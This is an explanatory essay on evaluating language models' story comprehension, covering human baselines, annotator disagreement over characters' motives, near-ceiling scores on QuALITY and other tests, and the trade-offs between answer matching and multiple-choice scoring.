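A model can usually refer back to the story while it answers, so human readers should be able to as well. In the OneStopQA pilot, people answered after the passage had disappeared, which is fine for finding bad items but adds a memory test that the model doesn't have to take. People and models should also get the same instructions, especially if these ask for the *best* explanation, and both should see the options in random order. Kang and colleagues recommend using the same items, options and scoring for both. In their study, giving people the original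 two to five options instead of just two lowered their accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting much the same information. Testers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human score, testers should explain why. These recommendations apply equally well to story tests.

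The testers should also report what they paid people and whether accuracy affected the pay. A bonus for correct answers is a reasonable incentive, though it didn't make Berzak and colleagues' online readers as accurate as the students. Online readers can also paste a story into a chatbot, and their score would then measure the chatbot's comprehension instead of their own. Supervising at least some readers in person helps prevent this.

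A human score is uncertain because both the readers and the stories are samples. With 12 readers, replacing one who scores 95% with one who scores 60% lowers the average by about three points. To account for both kinds of sampling, a tester can repeatedly draw readers and stories at random from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap between the model and the readers each time. The middle 95% of these gaps shows how large the real difference might be.

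### Agreement when a motive is open to interpretation

Readers can agree on an answer but disagree about a character's motive. Two people may both choose "She had given it away" and still disagree about whether Mara was sparing Jonas's feelings or avoiding a quarrel.

Now suppose that both motives are among the options, and that 60% of careful readers prefer the first and 40% the second. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would choose the less popular motive 32% of the time, so the key would depend heavily on who was on the panel. Requiring four of the five to agree would still let through 42% of such questions, and about a fifth of those would have the less popular motive as the key. Requiring eight out of ten would let through only 18%. Although a small panel is enough to catch a question that nobody can answer, distinguishing a widely shared reading from a slim majority takes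 a larger one.

Readers can also disagree because some are careless. If those who choose the less popular motive do as well as the others on the rest of the test, carelessness is unlikely. The designer can also ask them which sentences support their choice. If they can point to good evidence, the designer should change the question or the options, even if most readers chose the key.

Readers can often agree on questions that require interpretation when the text gives them enough evidence. Pang and colleagues examined 500 of the questions that had passed their checks and judged that 28% required interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. One of these asks how a character feels about the rest of her crew.

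Keeping questions that divide careful readers changes what a high score means. Suppose careful readers split 60 to 40 on a quarter of the items and agree on the rest, and the key is always the majority's answer. The average careful reader would score 90%. A model could score 100% by always choosing the most popular answer, but it would only be better than those readers at predicting what most people think.

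The popular answer may also depend on where the readers come from. Pang and colleagues note that their question writers and the people who wrote their texts were mostly American and relatively privileged and educated. Readers with similar backgrounds may agree on a motive that readers elsewhere would dispute, for example because the two groups have different ideas about what a sister owes her brother. Hiring more readers with the same background would not reveal the disagreement, so a designer who wants to make claims about readers in general has to recruit people from more than one background and compare their answers.

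## How current models score, with and without answer options

The strongest models now do at least as well on QuALITY as the human panels, which matched the answer key on 93.5% of questions. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave several models 214 QuALITY questions with the full texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.2% right, and GPT-5.4 and a DeepSeek model each got 94.4%. Gemini still got 93.5% right when it read only a much shorter version, full of symbols and abbreviations, that GPT-5.4 had written without seeing the questions. Most of the questions must therefore be about things that a good summary keeps.

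QuALITY can no longer show a gap between good models and people. That doesn't prove that the models read as well as people do, because the texts and questions have been online for years and may have been in the models' training data. Testing the same models without the stories would help show how many questions they can answer from memorized text or by guessing.

### Tests with older or weaker evidence

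The newest scores on the other well-known story tests mostly come from small models, older models or unusual conditions. *ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on DetectiveQA with its answer options. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) reports scores on DetectiveQA and NovelQA without options. The Decoder reported scores on Fiction.liveBench, which tests the same stories at several lengths.

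| Test | Conditions | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectiveQA | With options | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano | August 2026 | 62.5% each |
| DetectiveQA | No options, scenes looked up as needed | Qwen3 235B | June 2026 | 40.3% |
| NovelQA | No options, scenes looked up as needed | Qwen3 235B | June 2026 | 60.3% |
| Fiction.liveBench | Versions of 192,000 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Over 90% |

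Human readers score about 94% on DetectiveQA, far above the 62.5% in the table, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano are their makers' small, cheap models. The best score in Wizwand's list of published results, *Long-context Question Answering on DetectiveQA-En*, is 75.5%, from December 2025. Claude 3 Opus reached 82% when Xu and colleagues introduced the test in 2024, so the list evidently leaves out some strong models. These scores show that small models still do much worse than people on DetectiveQA, but not whether the best models do.

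Ou and Lapata's system divides a novel into scenes and builds an outline of its plotlines, which the model uses to choose which scenes to read. Without the system, the same Qwen3 model scored 51.8% on NovelQA when given as much of each novel as would fit in its context window. A smaller Qwen3 model with the system correctly answered 66% of the questions that needed one piece of evidence, but only 30% of those that needed several. GPT-4 scored 72% with answer options, but that result is too old to show how well today's best models would do.

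Fiction.liveBench has questions about the order of events and what characters think, according to Epoch AI. In The Decoder's 2025 figures, OpenAI's o3 answered every question correctly at lengths up to 8,000 tokens, so the short versions were already too easy to rank the best models. At 192,000 tokens, o3's accuracy fell sharply, while Gemini's stayed above 90%. These figures compare models only with each other. NoCha showed a wide gap between models and people, but its leading score of 67% also dates from early 2025.

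### How to read a score near the ceiling

Gemini scored 97.2% on QuALITY, missing six of 214 questions. A tester should read those six before counting them as comprehension errors, because the answer key may be wrong. When Pang and colleagues built QuALITY, their readers' votes overruled the question writer on about one question in 28, and some wrong keys probably remained. If 2% of the keys were wrong, a perfect reader would be marked wrong on about four of the 214. If several models choose the same "wrong" answer, the key may be at fault, although models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake.

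The six-question gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 could also be luck. If the questions are independent, the 95% range is about 94% to 99% for Gemini and 90% to 97% for GPT-5.4. Because both models answered the same questions, a better comparison counts the questions that only one of them got right. If Gemini's six errors were all among the 12 questions GPT-5.4 missed, two equally good models would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. If none of them were, the figure would be about 24%. The percentage scores alone don't show how many errors the two models shared.

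Small tests are much worse at telling good models apart. Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions at each length, so one question is worth almost three points, and a score of 90% has a standard error of five points. A model that gets 33 of the 36 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 78% to 97%. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. A tester would need about 1,500 questions to have a good chance of telling a 95% model from a 97% one, assuming the models' errors are independent.

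Guessing hides some failures, because a model that didn't understand a question may still answer it correctly. If it then guesses as well as it would without the story, we can estimate how often it failed to understand:

> share not understood = (1 − score) ÷ (1 − guessability)

By this estimate, a model that scores 97.2% misunderstood 3.7% of the questions if guessability is 25%, the chance level with four options. The share rises to 4.9% if guessability is 43%, as it was for an older model on QuALITY. If a current model could guess 80% of the answers, the share would be 14%. Two models with the same near-perfect score on different tests may therefore have misunderstood very different shares of the questions.

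### Taking the options away

One way to keep models from using the answer options to guess is to remove the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose *answer matching* in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The tested model is given the question without options and answers in its own words. A second model, the matcher, gets the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

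To show why options are a problem, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They tested it on options that it hadn't been trained on:

| Test | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

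HellaSwag's designers used BERT to filter out endings that were easy to reject. Other researchers later selected its better items to make GoldenSwag, and the trained classifier scored even higher on those. Filtering against one model or one kind of cue again left many cues that another model could find. But none of these is a test of reading whole stories, and as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, a model that sees the question doesn't necessarily use the cues.

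They then checked how well the matcher's marks agreed with correct ones. They measured agreement with *Scott's π*, which is 0 for agreement at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, a rule-based program could mark the written answers reliably. These are the agreements with that program's marks, using answers from Qwen2.5-7B:

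| Way of marking | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A very small model marked answers better with the reference answer than a very large one did without it. Overall accuracy is a poor check on a marking method, as these results show. Judging the options separately gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a π of 0.43 at that accuracy means the method marked more than a quarter of the questions wrongly, and the errors in each direction nearly cancelled out.

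On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two tests of advanced knowledge, two people marked the written answers against the reference answers. The best matchers agreed with them about as well as the two agreed with each other.

The 0.26 for multiple choice means that whether a model chose the right option often didn't match whether it could produce the answer. Marking errors don't explain the figure, since a program marks letters perfectly. The mismatch is a serious fault for Chandak and colleagues, who want to measure what models can produce. It matters less for a test meant only to measure whether a model can tell a correct account of a story from an incorrect one.

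Removing the options also changed the models' rankings. Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best model scored 60%. Removing the options may therefore make a test useful again if it had seemed too easy.

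### Why a story test might keep them

Answer matching works only if a question has one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the multiple-choice questions they examined because, without the options, the questions were too vague or had several good answers. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. In a set of questions about motives, at least as large a share would probably have to be dropped.

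Suppose the question is why Mara told Jonas she had lost the ticket, and the reference answer is "She had given it away". A model might write any of these:

- She didn't want Jonas to know what she had done with his present.
- She wanted to spare his feelings.
- She no longer had it.
- It had fallen out of her pocket.

The first answer is a better explanation than the reference, but a strict matcher could reject it because it omits that she gave the ticket away. The second is reasonable but goes beyond the text. The third is true but too vague to show understanding, though a lenient matcher might accept it. Only the last is clearly wrong. When a question has answer options, its writer has already decided how specific the answer should be and which contrast the question is about.

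Options also make wrong answers easy to count by type, if each distractor represents a particular mistake. Written answers contain the same information and sometimes more, but someone has to sort them.

Marking with a program is exact, and anyone can repeat it years later. A matcher adds its own errors, and the company that runs it may withdraw it. Open-weight matchers remain available, and Chandak and colleagues found that rankings barely changed when they switched between three of them. They did not test whether a model could get credit by giving vague answers or several answers at once, so they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matcher scores. Readers can then be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

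Answer options don't necessarily make a test cheaper to run. Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer answers when they had options. They often worked out an answer, found that it matched none of the options, and started again. On a test with whole novels, either method is likely to cost little compared with having the model read the book.

Some open-ended questions can be scored without a matcher. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes WHODUNIT, in which models name the culprit in published mysteries and an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the culprit's name. This scoring is easy and exact, but a correct name doesn't show whether the model knows the culprit's motive.

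Questions without answer options still need a no-story test, because GPT-4 answered about a third of NovelQA's questions correctly in its own words without being given the novels.

Options can still distort scores for reasons unrelated to the story. Fu gave a small Qwen model every paragraph that DetectiveQA's annotators had marked as a clue, followed by the options in their original order. The model got 79% of the questions right when the correct answer was D, but only 22% to 53% when it was A, B or C. A prompt that didn't list the options narrowed the range to between 47% and 62%. Rotating the options would reveal this problem while keeping them in the prompt.

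### What written answers about stories add

LiteraryQA is a cleaned-up selection of NarrativeQA's open questions. Ou and Lapata used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the models' answers, and counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the accepted references. Qwen3 235B scored 60.2% when it was given as much of each book as it could take in, and 69.2% with the scene system.

Without the scene system, the same model scored only 33.7% on DetectiveQA with no options. Part of the difference between the two tests may come from how their questions were written. LiteraryQA's questions were written for free-form answers, whereas for DetectiveQA Ou and Lapata used the text of the correct option as the reference answer. That text can be more specific than the question requires, so a matcher may reject a good answer.

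Random guessing could explain the whole gap between scores with and without options on DetectiveQA. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 44.2% with options in Zhu, Yang and colleagues' test, and a similar version scored 30.9% without them in Ou and Lapata's. If the first model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 26% of the answers, which is below the second model's score. However, the two tests used different sets of questions and may have cut the novels differently.

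CharToM-QA allows a closer comparison because it asks the same 1,035 questions with and without answer options. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, built it from notes that people had written in reading apps about characters in 20 classic novels. Annotators picked out the parts about what a character believed, intended, felt or wanted. GPT-4o turned these into full statements and then into questions, and wrote three distractors for each question.

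For written answers, Zhou and colleagues divide the reference answer into its main points. *Bonus point coverage* is the share of these points that a model's answers include, and the *penalty rate* is the share of answers that contain something wrong or inappropriate. For the question about Mara's lie, the points might be that she had given the ticket away and that she didn't want Jonas to find out. An answer that included both points but added that she had sold the ticket would get full coverage and count towards the penalty rate.

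Here are GPT-4o's results in English, first with no surrounding text from the novel and then with 2,000 tokens of it:

| | Belief | Intention | Emotion | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 58.7% → 54.7% | 52.3% → 51.4% | 53.1% → 51.8% | 56.3% → 55.0% |
| Bonus point coverage | 41.4% → 44.4% | 34.3% → 34.6% | 34.0% → 36.1% | 51.9% → 52.8% |
| Penalty rate | 65.7% → 51.7% | 70.0% → 60.0% | 69.1% → 61.1% | 60.3% → 47.7% |

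GPT-4o's written answers show that it used the extra text, because they contained fewer false or inappropriate statements, though it found few additional points. A tester who saw only the multiple-choice scores would conclude that the text did not help. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied largely on memorized knowledge of these famous books and their reviews, which would help explain why more text hardly changed their choices.

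The penalty rates are probably too high. The models had to keep their answers to about the length of the reference, and some answers that ran over were cut off. GPT-4o also marked the answers, including its own, after helping to write the questions and references. Its marks agreed with human marks better than older automatic measures did, but that is a lower standard than agreeing with people as well as people agree with each other.

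Zhou and colleagues gave people only questions with answer options, because they considered it almost infeasible to have people write answers to every question. Eight people who had doctorates or were studying for them answered 150 questions in Chinese. With the longer extracts, people who had read the book got 62.0% right, and people who had not read it got 48.7%. DeepSeek-R1, the best of three models on these questions, also got 48.7%. With the shortest extracts, DeepSeek-R1 got 54.0% and people who had read the book got 59.3%. With 150 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance.

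Educated people who know the book scored 62%, which suggests that even good readers can't get close to 100% on these items. Two annotators checked 100 of the readers' notes and judged 13% open to interpretation and 7% inappropriate. GPT-4o's distractors may also include other defensible readings. A current model that scored 65% would match these readers, but it might only be predicting which interpretation the test's authors preferred. The models tested were released in early 2025 or before, so the results don't show whether today's models still trail people who know the books.

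Longer written answers have more room to include the expected points. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test about people in videos, Claude's answers to open questions averaged 52 words and Gemini's 16, and Claude scored higher, 76 to 67. Claude's answers may have been better, but without a length limit, a tester can't rule out that the extra words helped. A limit that is too tight leaves too little room for the expected points, as in CharToM-QA.

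Honkaku Bench's *Can an AI solve a murder?* uses 70 unpublished mysteries from a college-level competition and gives partial credit for the culprit, the method and the deductions. A model solves a case if it earns at least 90% of the credit. Claude Fable 5 earned 68% on average but solved only 34% of the cases. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 10% to 13%. A multiple-choice question about the culprit would give full marks to a model that named the right person for the wrong reasons. But the cases include locked rooms and disguised probability puzzles, so a low score may reflect difficulty with logic more than with people's motives.

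A designer can get some of the benefits of both formats by asking each question twice, in separate prompts, first without options and then with them. If a model writes that Mara's ticket fell out of her pocket but then picks the right option, it probably guessed or used a cue in the options. If it writes a good explanation and then picks a distractor, the distractor may be a second correct answer. Two people could mark a few hundred of the written answers to check whether the matcher can be trusted with the rest.
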